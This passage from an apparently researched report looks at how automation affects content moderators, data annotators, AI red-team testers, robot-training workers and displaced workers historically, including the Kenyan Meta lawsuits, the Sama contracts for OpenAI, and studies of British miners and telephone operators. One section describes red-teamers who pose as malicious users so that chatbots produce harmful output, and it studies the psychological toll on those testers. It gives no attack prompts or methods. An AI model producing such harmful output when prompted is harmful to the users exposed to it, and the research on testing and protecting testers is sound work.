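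TikTok announced about 300 job cuts in Dublin in July, most of them in the division that handles moderation. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the company cited AI and automation among its reasons, and that some staff moved to new roles, which reduced the losses. TikTok had already cut jobs in the Netherlands and Germany, and in late 2024 it put more than 100 safety jobs at risk in the United Kingdom. RMIT notes that TikTok may give more moderation work to outside "business partnerships", in which case people in another country could take over both the jobs and the exposure to disturbing content.

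Nobody appears to have published a study of what the Dublin moderators did next. Some may have found less distressing work that pays as well. Outsourced moderators are among the lowest-paid people in the industry, so those with other options could lose little. Anyone who is already ill is likely to lose more.

### Treatment after the contract ends

Like black lung, the psychological damage can outlast the job. Kanyanya examined the Kenyan moderators about a year after they stopped moderating and found many "still in a precarious emotional state", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Losing the job could have contributed to this. Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the claimants, says the long court case has also made it harder to find work and support a family.

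These jobs were lost because Meta closed the Nairobi hub in 2023 and moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, not because of AI. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) describes the moderators' claim that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Many also lost their work permits. Their experience is still the best available guide to what happens to traumatized moderators when the work stops, whatever the reason.

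Moderators' care may easily end with the contract. Meta says its agreements with contractors set out what it expects on counselling, but moderators got that support through an employer they no longer have. The Kenyan claimants say that even during the job, their medical cover was worth 50,000 or 75,000 shillings, about a month's pay. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that Meta and both contractors deny the claims and say they had on-site professionals to look after moderators' mental health.

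A Kenyan judge tried to make the moderators' medical care independent of their jobs. In June 2023 the judge ordered Meta to provide them with medical, psychiatric and psychological care while the case continued. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was based abroad and did not employ the moderators, but it lost on appeal in September 2024.

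The moderators expected a ruling on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed it without setting a date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology industry, was still calling for compensation.

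The Dublin cuts could leave people in the same position. The union's four public demands in April covered negotiations, redundancy pay, talks with the government and the cooling-off period, but not treatment after the job ends. A platform that automates moderation to protect people could pay for that treatment out of the savings.

### When the model is wrong

If a platform mistakenly removes a harmless post, the author loses an audience and possibly an account. If it mistakenly leaves up a threat or a video of a killing, other users see it, and some of the exposure moves from paid moderators to people who never agreed to it.

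Human moderators make both kinds of mistake too. University of Queensland researchers found that harsh working conditions, including high targets, affect moderators' decisions. It is therefore fair to compare the models with a person who has 19 seconds per post rather than with a careful judge. By that standard, the models look only slightly better. If people got 100 decisions wrong, a 13% improvement would leave 87 wrong. Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast, that models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

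Even a low error rate affects many people on a platform of this size. If 1% of the 20 million violent and graphic posts that Meta removed in one quarter were within the rules, it wrongly took down 200,000, perhaps including news footage of a war. Models can also make errors more uniform. Two moderators may misread the same joke in different ways, but a model that misclassifies posts in a dialect will probably keep doing so until someone corrects it. Speakers of that dialect then bear most of the harm, which the average error rate would hardly show.

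Appeals could limit the damage if enough people remain to hear them. Appeals are less useful for harmful posts that the model misses, because the victims may not know the posts exist.

For some users, though, the old system was so poor that models could be a large improvement. In another Kenyan lawsuit, two Ethiopian researchers and a human rights group accuse Facebook of promoting hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and removing them too slowly or not at all. One of the researchers, Fisseha Tekle, received death threats on the platform. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. If the new systems work well in Ethiopia's languages, they could protect people whom Meta had too few human moderators to protect. Meta's announcement gives no error rates by language, so Ethiopian users have little way of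 knowing how well the systems work for them.

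## Training the machines: annotators, testers and remote operators

Data annotators view and label violent posts so that software can learn to remove similar ones before anyone else sees them. Testers prompt AI systems to produce harmful answers, people in India film their own hands so that robots can copy the movements, and operators in Manila steer robots that restock shops in Tokyo. In *Automation Is a Myth*, Munn argues that supposedly autonomous technology depends on a great deal of human labour, including "precarious and exploitative piecework". These jobs support that claim, but the harm in them could still be much smaller than the harm the machines remove.

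### How a label trains a filter

A chatbot learns to write from an enormous amount of internet text, some of it violent, racist or sexually abusive. GPT-3, the predecessor of OpenAI's ChatGPT, was prone to repeating such things. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, explains that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training text by hand, so OpenAI built a filter. A list of banned words would not have been enough, because the same words can appear in a threat, a news report and a victim's testimony. The filter has to learn the difference from examples that come with the right answer:

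1. A worker reads a passage and labels it, for instance as sexual abuse, hate speech or violence.
2. A more senior worker checks the label.
3. The filter estimates how likely the passage is to belong to each category. The training software compares this estimate with the label and adjusts the filter to reduce the error.
4. After many passages, the filter can judge text that no worker has read. Engineers decide how confident it must be before it blocks something.
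5. The filter checks the chatbot's answers before users see them. It can also remove abusive text from the training data of later models.

The worker reads the passage once, while the filter may go on to check millions of conversations.

Some passages have no obvious label. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story that began with a rape but in which the victim later seemed willing. The document Perrigo saw records no answer.

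### The OpenAI contracts in Kenya

OpenAI sent its text to Sama, the contractor that also moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. Around three dozen people worked on it between November 2021 and March 2022. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail. Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read payslips and internal documents. Sama disputes parts of the account:

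| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | rare and unhelpful | individual and group sessions, available at any time |

OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty.

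The price of the work allows a rough check on the disputed quota. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour and put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. The team would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at the workers' figure of 150 to 250. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. The workers could still be right if several people labelled each passage, as often happens in annotation.

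Junior labellers earned a base salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Their hourly pay was close to $1.52, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four people are too few to show how common this was, but their accounts suggest that text alone can cause harm.

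In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which Sama categorized as child sexual abuse. OpenAI says it never wanted those and blames a miscommunication. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its OpenAI projects. Managers told the labellers that the company didn't want to expose them to such content again, and the labellers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Some lost their jobs, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of a junior labeller's pay before commission.

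### Annotators since then

Much annotation is tedious rather than traumatic. FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* describes Silpa Subhash, an Indian annotator who draws boxes around objects such as motorcycles and handbags in street scenes, 1,000 to a task. Women annotators said that a salary of 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month had helped them get away from abusive husbands or pay off hospital bills. But some projects involve grim material. A model that writes autopsy reports, for example, needs people to sort and annotate its examples, according to AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

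Complaints about the terms of the work are more widespread. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, describes short contracts, a lack of written terms and software that tracks keystrokes and errors in real time. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that guarantees fair pay, breaks and psychological support. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association's members also do the labour behind sex chatbots. Low pay and insecurity also affect workers in richer countries. According to AFP, GlobalLogic, an American subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay.

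The largest recent loss of annotation jobs was in Nairobi. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave 1,108 workers notice of redundancy because Meta had ended a major contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to save the work.

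Workers' complaints to journalists are at least as plausible a cause of these job losses as AI. In February, Sama workers said they were seeing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex. Meta ended the contract less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that Meta was reacting to the complaints, and RMIT dates the termination to February.

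### Testers who attack the model

Labelled examples cover the kinds of harm engineers already know about. To find others, AI companies use testers, called red-teamers, who write requests as a malicious user might and record what the model produces. RMIT reports that one of Meta's AI trainers spent "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile".

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that testing AI can hurt people in ways that viewing harmful material does not. A tester has to think like an abuser and succeed at it, which can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame of acting against one's own values. Their evidence is mostly indirect. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than others who had seen similar violence. In a separate experiment, volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs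 of stress, though they knew she wasn't real. The veterans are a poor comparison, because a tester harms nobody. The virtual shocks are a much closer one, but stress during a laboratory session doesn't show that testing causes lasting illness.

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence, from a survey of 67 moderators, annotators and testers and interviews with 22. The testers worked with content for a median of 15 hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 for most of the whole group, but only nine of the 67 were testers, so their figures are very uncertain. Across the group, people with longer exposure slept worse. The correlation was 0.36 for hours per week and 0.43 for hours without a break, so breaks may matter as well as total hours. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Some testers felt worse about themselves the better they became at making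 a model misbehave. One found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts and be able to think "I didn't come up with this".

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), twenty Koreans from regional universities, which many employers look down on, spent up to 45 minutes getting chatbots to produce insults about people like them. Their distress was much higher afterwards than before, but their self-esteem did not measurably change. Five had worrying reactions, such as shame or a pounding heart, but 14 wanted more time, and some felt empowered because they were protecting others. Kim and colleagues had screened out seven applicants who seemed vulnerable, and they measured distress immediately after the session, so the results don't show how doing this every week would affect someone.

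Most proposed protections come from other professions. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers borrow actors' routines for stepping out of a role, use separate accounts for testing and talk to colleagues about how the work felt. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds warnings, breaks and a choice of topics. These borrowed protections need to be tested, because one technique that Pendse and colleagues mention, imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen, later made no difference in the experiment by McDonough and colleagues. Giving each tester fewer hours is more likely to help, and companies could also have models write more of the attacks, as some researchers are trying to do.

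### Filming hands for robots

Robots can't learn to fold a shirt from internet text. The best training data come from a person steering a robot through the task, but this method is slow and expensive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), Fernando Flores can spend eight hours a day steering a robot to pour the same cup of coffee. Simulations are cheaper but don't accurately model how heavy real objects are or how they bend. Companies have therefore turned to video from head-mounted cameras, which records how people's hands move.

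Much of this work is in India. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers there wear cameras, and Zhou's *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (2026) describes a similar mobilization in China. The table shows that pay varies enormously. It draws on Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), Kava's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) and, for an American comparison, Compton's *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (2026).

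| Work | Pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Filming housework at home, Chennai | 250 rupees an hour (just over $2) | Dawn |
| Wearing a camera at a market stall, Bengaluru | 300 rupees an hour, soon cut to 200 | Kava |
| Acting out kitchen tasks in a rented flat, Bengaluru | 25,000 rupees a month | Kava |
| Wearing a camera in a garment factory, near Delhi | a carton of mango drink | The India Forum |
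| Walking a robot dog, San Francisco | $20 an hour | Compton |

The market traders earned good money. A tailor at one of the Delhi factories made 15,108 rupees a month, or about 73 rupees an hour over 26 eight-hour days. Even after the rate cut, the traders got nearly three times that, on top of their usual takings. But they had no written contract, and Kava found that the staffing company Instawork had lowered the rate without warning. Instawork says contributors see the rate before they accept. Sushmitha, a tailor with a shop in the market, knew the robot might one day do her job, and said it "doesn't feel okay" but she was getting paid.

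Studio work can be duller. Rani N., an engineering graduate, films about 90 four-minute clips of herself folding towels each day, which adds up to six hours. She told AFP that the work was "tolerable".

The garment workers near Delhi had the worst terms. For two weeks in spring 2026, two factories made them wear cameras without explaining why. Egolab.AI, the start-up running the trial, offered factory owners free reports on how their staff spent the day. One sample report included the warning "51% of idle time is socialising". Egolab states in its sales material that workers take part voluntarily, but the workers interviewed said supervisors kept telling them to put the cameras back on. Some got headaches from the heat. Workers took the cameras off so often that the footage was of little use, and the trial ended. In this case, surveillance harmed the remaining workers long before any robot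 could do the sewing.

Cost may push companies towards factories like these. By one estimate, robotics laboratories could spend over $1.5 billion in three years on between 100 million and 1 billion hours of footage. That is about $15 an hour for the smaller amount and $1.50 for the larger, and the lower rate is less than the woman in Chennai earns. The laboratories could therefore buy a billion hours for that sum only if much of the footage were nearly free.

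The filming won't replace many lost jobs either. Even a billion hours of it would be full-time work for only about 170,000 people for three years, while Bangladesh's garment industry alone employs around four million.

### Operating robots from another country

About 60 people in Manila monitor robots that restock drinks and other goods in Tokyo convenience stores, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of a report by the news site Rest of World. Their employer, Astro Robotics, had just over 30 such workers in December 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023). When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to retrieve it.

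The robots need help about 4% of the time, which can still add up to steady work for their operators. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* reports that there are over 300 stores, with monitoring day and night. If a quarter of the operators are on duty at once, each watches about 20 robots, and nearly one of the 20 could need help at any moment.

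Operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month. In 2022 the robots' maker, Telexistence, advertised for pilots at 1,450 yen (about $11) an hour or more, according to SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted* (2022). That is roughly $1,800 for a 160-hour month, so the Manila operators earn about a sixth as much. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* quotes the founder of Astro Robotics as saying it is hard to find anyone in Japan to stack shelves, so few Japanese workers may have lost out. The operators' jobs may not last, because Telexistence is passing data from their work to a San Francisco company that wants to build robots that need no operator.

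International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) describes another such company, Aktoria Robotics, a start-up that rents out remote operators for tasks that robots can't yet finish alone. In dangerous work, remote operation could remove a hazard almost completely. The head of one Indian data company imagines that "a welder in India could be managing a welder-robot in Prague". That welder would breathe no fumes, just as the operator of a sewer robot stays in the street. The wage might be low, but the physical danger would not have moved to India with the job.

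### Does total exposure fall?

For safety filters, the claim that automation merely moves the harm is probably wrong if it refers to total exposure, because a filter can reuse what it learned from each label. The calculation is simple:

hours spared = posts handled without a person × time a person would have spent on each − hours of labelling and testing

The OpenAI contracts took about 12,000 hours. A moderator who spends 19 seconds on each post, as in India, would view about 2.3 million posts in that time. If a filter built with 12,000 hours of labeling spared moderators even one in eight of the 20 million violent and graphic posts that Meta removes in a quarter, then within three months it would prevent more exposure than the labeling caused. OpenAI's filter classified text rather than video, and a video filter might need many more labels, but the estimate leaves a lot of room for error.

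The result depends on what the filter is compared with. Nobody was going to review ChatGPT's conversations by hand. Without a filter, its users would have seen more abusive answers, or OpenAI might have held the chatbot back. Compared with having no chatbot, the labellers' exposure was an extra harm, which they bore for the benefit of users and OpenAI.

A lower total can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. The 12,000 hours come to about 330 for each of three dozen labellers, who read one disturbing passage after another. A proper test would need these numbers:

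| Number needed | What is known |
|---|---|
| Hours spent labelling disturbing material | about 12,000 for the OpenAI contracts, estimated from their price |
| Hours spent testing | a median of 15 a week, from nine testers |
| How often a filter needs new labels | Perrigo's investigation doesn't cover this |
| Posts handled without a person looking | Meta's removals give an upper limit for the posts it took down |
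| Illness per hour of exposure | unclear, because the studies cover selected groups |

The last of these is the hardest to establish. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which used clinical interviews to diagnose moderators, suggests that some of them face a higher risk of mental illness and that testers and annotators may too. But it cautions that the results don't show that moderating is the cause.

AI can now also reduce the hours people spend labelling. A language model can label passages or write new examples, leaving people to check a sample and decide the difficult cases. RMIT reports that companies are increasingly replacing workers who do basic classification with specialists, and that advertisements for annotators with PhDs are now fairly common. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees are doing this work. AI has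 probably taken over much of the routine labelling, but these accounts give no figure for its share. Job cuts are a poor guide to that share, because the causes of those in Nairobi and at Covalen in Dublin are uncertain. A developer could show the share for its own filters by publishing how many of the labels came from people, and could also publish how many of those people had to read or watch disturbing material.

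Folding a towel on camera harms almost no one, but the recording can help train every robot a company sells, while the person who made it is paid for a few minutes. Ponni, who is 55 and makes flower garlands by a road in Bengaluru, has also been paid to record her movements with a phone worn on her forehead. She expects trouble for "the next generation" who might have to do work like hers.

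## What happens to displaced workers

Almost nobody kept track of McDowell County's coal loaders, Softex's knitters or Covalen's moderators after they lost their jobs. Economists have followed other displaced workers through payroll and death records, some for more than twenty years. Most of these workers were men who had held steady jobs in rich countries, and many lost their jobs to recessions or closures rather than machines. Even so, the studies give the best available estimate of how much losing a job harms a person.

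### Measuring the cost of a lost job

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff understates the loss, because the worker also misses later pay rises. Researchers need to know what the worker would have earned by staying. Nobody can observe that, so they use similar workers who kept their jobs:

cost of job loss = change in similar workers' earnings − change in displaced workers' earnings

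Suppose a displaced worker's pay falls from $23,000 to $20,000 while similar workers' pay rises from $23,000 to $26,000. The job loss has cost the worker $6,000 a year, not $3,000.

This comparison works only if the two groups are similar. Employers often dismiss their least productive or least healthy staff, who might have done badly anyway, and some people who leave a firm have quit for something better. Researchers therefore concentrate on mass layoffs, because when a firm closes or sheds a third of its staff, most of those who leave did nothing to cause it.

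Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, set the pattern for later research. They used the quarterly earnings of a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workforce from 1974 to 1986. They studied workers who had been with the same firm since at least 1974, of whom 9,568 left between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 stayed. They counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

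Six years after a mass layoff, displaced workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss of 25% of their old earnings. Their earnings had barely recovered since the third year. Their pay had started falling about three years before they left, as their firms got into trouble, so a comparison with their last year at the firm would have missed nearly half the loss.

Displaced workers lost earnings even when they moved to a similar job. Manufacturing workers who found a new job in exactly the same industry were still 20% below their expected earnings after six years, and those who left manufacturing were 38% below. Much of what they lost must have been tied to the old employer, such as seniority or unusually good pay. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that a stronger local economy would have reduced the average loss by only about 30%.

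The displaced workers' loss was $1,500 a quarter measured against workers elsewhere, but $1,200 measured against colleagues who kept their jobs at the same firm, so those colleagues had also fallen behind workers elsewhere.

The 25% figure leaves out people who went a full calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, including those who never worked again. On the other hand, Pennsylvania had a severe recession in these years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek found smaller losses in Connecticut, more than 30% at first and up to 15% after six years.

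### Job loss and early death

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006. It studied men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, at firms with at least 50 staff. In the year after losing their jobs in a mass layoff, these men had a death rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank over time, but the rate was still 10% to 15% higher after twenty years. If that increase lasted for life, losing a job at 40 would reduce a man's life expectancy by 1.0 to 1.5 years.

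One objection is that firms may have dismissed the men who were already ill. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms, so that an employer's choice of whom to dismiss couldn't affect the comparison. Death rates still rose at the firms with layoffs, by about as much as the main results would predict.

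Lower pay probably explains much of the long-term effect. Men with larger earnings losses had larger increases in mortality, and the usual link between income and death rates would account for 50% to 75% of the long-term rise in mortality. But depression could have both reduced a man's earnings and shortened his life, so this doesn't prove that lower pay caused any of the deaths. The records also don't show who lost their health insurance.

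#### Would the machine still save lives?

In the hypothetical mine, the machine saves no lives on balance if job loss causes 2.4 extra deaths a year per 1,000 displaced workers. The Pennsylvania results provide a real figure for comparison. Between 1987 and 1993, 5.15 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, against 3.67 of every 1,000 men who were not displaced, a gap of about 1.5. The displaced men had earned slightly less before losing their jobs, and adjusting for past earnings reduces the average effect over the whole period by about a quarter. The same reduction would bring the gap to about 1.1.

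Both figures are well below 2.4. The mine's machine would still save lives, though only 0.7 to 0.9 a year instead of 1.7. But if the alternative is a mine made safe for all 1,000 workers, the break-even point is 1.0, and the machine would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented.

Few jobs are as deadly as working in that mine. Logging kills about 1.1 American workers per 1,000 a year. If displaced loggers died at the Pennsylvania rates, replacing all of them would at best prevent about as many deaths as it caused. Truck driving kills 0.26 per 1,000, so at the same rates automation would cause four to six deaths among displaced drivers for every driver it saved from a fatal accident, leaving aside other road users.

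The calculation relies on a sample of men with long service at larger firms, who had a lot to lose, in a state with few other jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter think their results may therefore somewhat overstate the average effect. There were too few women with such stable jobs to study. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age showed little effect, probably because they could draw a pension and get public health insurance. For younger men just after a layoff, the balance is worse, since doubling the normal death rate of 3.67 would raise it by more than even the 2.4 threshold.

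European results vary. Eliason and Storrie found in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) that men's risk of death rose by 44% in the four years after their workplaces closed in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. An early Finnish study found no such increase. Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues later found in *In Sickness and in Health* (2020) that when a man lost his job, both he and his partner became more likely to die. A study that followed only displaced workers would miss the partner's risk. European countries generally have better health coverage, and in some of them job loss reduces earnings much less, so the American death rates may not apply there.

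Death rates across the whole population tend to fall in recessions, which seems to contradict these findings. But most people keep their jobs in a recession and may work fewer hours, which gives them more free time without the loss of years of income.

### Britain's coal miners

British miners lost more than the workers in Pennsylvania did. In 1985, after a year-long strike, the government began to withdraw the subsidies that kept many pits open. More than 200,000 miners, almost 90% of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994. New machines weren't the main reason, but the closures show how much miners lose when they are laid off and have no other mines to go to.

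*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,152 of these miners for up to 15 years. No group of miners kept their jobs throughout, so the study matched each miner with a manual worker in manufacturing of similar age, pay and hours. The table compares the results with the American ones.

| Workers | Loss of earnings in the first year | Loss later on | Reported by |
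|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, those in mass layoffs | over 30% | up to 15% after 6 years | *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* |
| Pennsylvania, men with some earnings every year | about 40% | about 15% after 11 years | Sullivan and von Wachter |
| British miners, when in work | 40% | 20% after 15 years | Rud and colleagues |
| British miners, including those without work | 90% | 30% after 15 years | Rud and colleagues |

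Over 15 years the miners lost the equivalent of four to six years' pay. The six-year estimate counts miners missing from the records as earning nothing, although some were probably self-employed. The four-year estimate includes only those who had found another job.

This loss may overstate the harm to workers. Mining paid well partly because it was dangerous, and Rud and colleagues can't rule out that some of the lost wages were danger pay. A former miner who earns a fifth less in a warehouse but no longer breathes coal dust may think that a fair exchange. But about a third of the highest estimate comes from lost employment, and former miners without work don't have a safer job in return for their lost wages.

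Many former miners never returned to work. Rud and colleagues cite a study by Fieldhouse and Hollywood, who found that only about 30% of people who had been miners in 1981 had jobs in 1991. Around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Researchers call this "hidden unemployment". Sickness benefits in Britain paid more than unemployment benefit and didn't require people to look for work, so former miners who claimed them weren't counted as unemployed.

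Most of these men may not have been faking their illnesses. Years underground had left many with bad backs or damaged lungs, and pit managers might have found lighter work for a man whom no new employer would hire. Mining made him ill, but he became permanently unemployed only because the pit closed. Neither an official count of the unemployed nor a count of mining accidents would have included him.

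Retraining and support for new businesses had limited success, and the former coalfields are still among the poorest parts of Britain. British miners were less likely to move away than other specialized workers, such as metalworkers, whereas many Appalachian miners had left for Detroit and Chicago.

### The telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied a case in which a machine clearly did cause the job losses. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, AT&T installed mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves, in exchanges serving more than half the network. Most smaller cities switched over all at once, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare them with similar cities where operators still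 connected the calls.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. To find out what happened to them, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to follow women from one census to the next, even if they had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

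Ten years later, operators in the cities that had switched who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Those who had been over 25 at the earlier census were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. In a US government survey of 78 displaced operators during the first year after the switch, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and 27 had no job.

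Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were just as likely to have a job as young women in cities that still used operators, and there is no sign that local wages fell significantly. More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses. Much of the secretarial work was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. This adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

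### Harm to a generation and harm to a community

The operators illustrate harm to a generation, which falls on the people who hold the job when the machine arrives and fades as they retire or die. The British miners illustrate harm to a community, which also falls on people who never had the job, including shopkeepers and children still at school, and can continue after the last displaced worker has died.

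Automatic telephone switches harmed one generation of workers, but they removed about 2% of young women's jobs in each city, and other employers were hiring. In the British coalfields, the pit was often the main employer for miles around, so its closure harmed whole communities. The kind of harm depends less on the number of jobs lost nationally than on how large a share of local work disappears, how fast it disappears, and whether other employers want the same workers.

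Researchers can tell whether the harm extends beyond the displaced workers' generation by checking whether the next group of school leavers finds work as easily as people their age elsewhere. If they do, most of the harm is confined to one generation, and payments to the displaced workers can make up for much of it. If they don't, the area also needs new employers, because a 50-year-old miner's redundancy pay doesn't help a daughter find her first job.

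### Two settlements

#### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast of the United States agreed to mechanization in exchange for payment. Their union, the ILWU, had won rules that limited the size of each load and set how many men had to handle it. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (PMA, 1960) removed most of these rules. It gave employers, represented by the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), the right to change working methods, bring in machines and stop hiring men they didn't need.

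In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for retirement and other benefits and guaranteed a minimum weekly income if the new methods reduced the men's hours. The agreement also banned "speed up", which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. Amazon's pickers have no such protection in their contracts.

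The fund totaled $29 million. Split evenly among the roughly 15,000 men in the union in 1971, it would come to about $1,900 each, or about $20,000 in today's money. *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, on the local history site FoundSF, puts the employers' savings at about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, so the fund was worth about a seventh of what they saved. Workers also got wage increases during those years.

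Such a sum would not have supported a man for long if he lost his job for good, but the agreement aimed to shrink the workforce through retirement instead of dismissal. It covered only "fully registered" men. Newer men with partial registration and casual workers got nothing from the fund, although the machines threatened their work at least as much. The income guarantee did not cover hours lost to a drop in trade.

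Shipping containers cut the work sharply, and in July 1971, after eleven years of peace, the dockworkers began their first coastwide strike in 23 years. They stopped work for 134 days in all, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and 18 hours for the partially registered. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 per member.

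Fully registered dockworkers who worked full time earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to PMA's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The employers publish this figure to show how generous they are, and it excludes casual workers. It also doesn't cover what happened to men who would have become dockworkers if ships still needed large crews to unload them. But it shows that mechanization can leave the remaining workers with better pay if they have the power to bargain for it.

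#### Germany's last coal mines

Germany closed its hard-coal mines over about sixty years, while Britain closed most of its mines in little more than a decade. The German industry employed around 600,000 people in the late 1950s and about 33,000 in 2007. That year, the government, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidized mining by 2018 without compulsory layoffs. Underground workers could stop at 50 and receive an allowance for up to five years until their miners' pension began. Younger men moved to the remaining pits or trained for other work. The last mine, in Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

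This was very expensive. Subsidies were about €2.5 billion a year around the time of the agreement, or roughly €75,000 per worker. Most of that money kept loss-making pits open rather than compensating the miners. A faster closure with generous payments might have cost less but would have put many more men out of work at once.

German taxpayers paid for the miners' settlement because the mines had no profits to share, whereas the dock employers could pay out of what the machines saved them. Both settlements relied heavily on early retirement. The Pennsylvania results support that choice, since job loss did little damage to the health of men close to a pension.

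The German agreement protected the miners better than it protected their towns. Workers at the mines' suppliers had no equivalent guarantee, and young people in the Ruhr lost the apprenticeships the pits had offered. Gelsenkirchen, once one of the region's major mining towns, still has one of the highest unemployment rates in Germany. The slow closure gave the region decades to attract universities and new industries, which probably limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

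Employers may be able to compensate displaced workers in full, even for losses as large as those of the British miners, who lost the equivalent of four to six years' pay. A machine that replaces a worker saves that worker's wages every year. At Softex, the saved wages would have covered the price of the knitting machines in less than three years, and another four to six years of savings would have paid for losses as heavy as the miners'. The knitters probably lost much less because other factories were hiring. In competitive industries, though, customers may receive much of the gain as lower prices, leaving employers with less to share.

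### Informal workers in poor countries

Much of the loss for displaced workers in Pennsylvania came from giving up seniority and pay that no other employer would match. Informal workers, such as sewer cleaners in Delhi and ship cutters in Chattogram, get little of either, so their earnings may fall less. Blattman and Dercon's experiment in Ethiopia is consistent with this, since applicants who missed out on a factory job earned about as much as those who got one.

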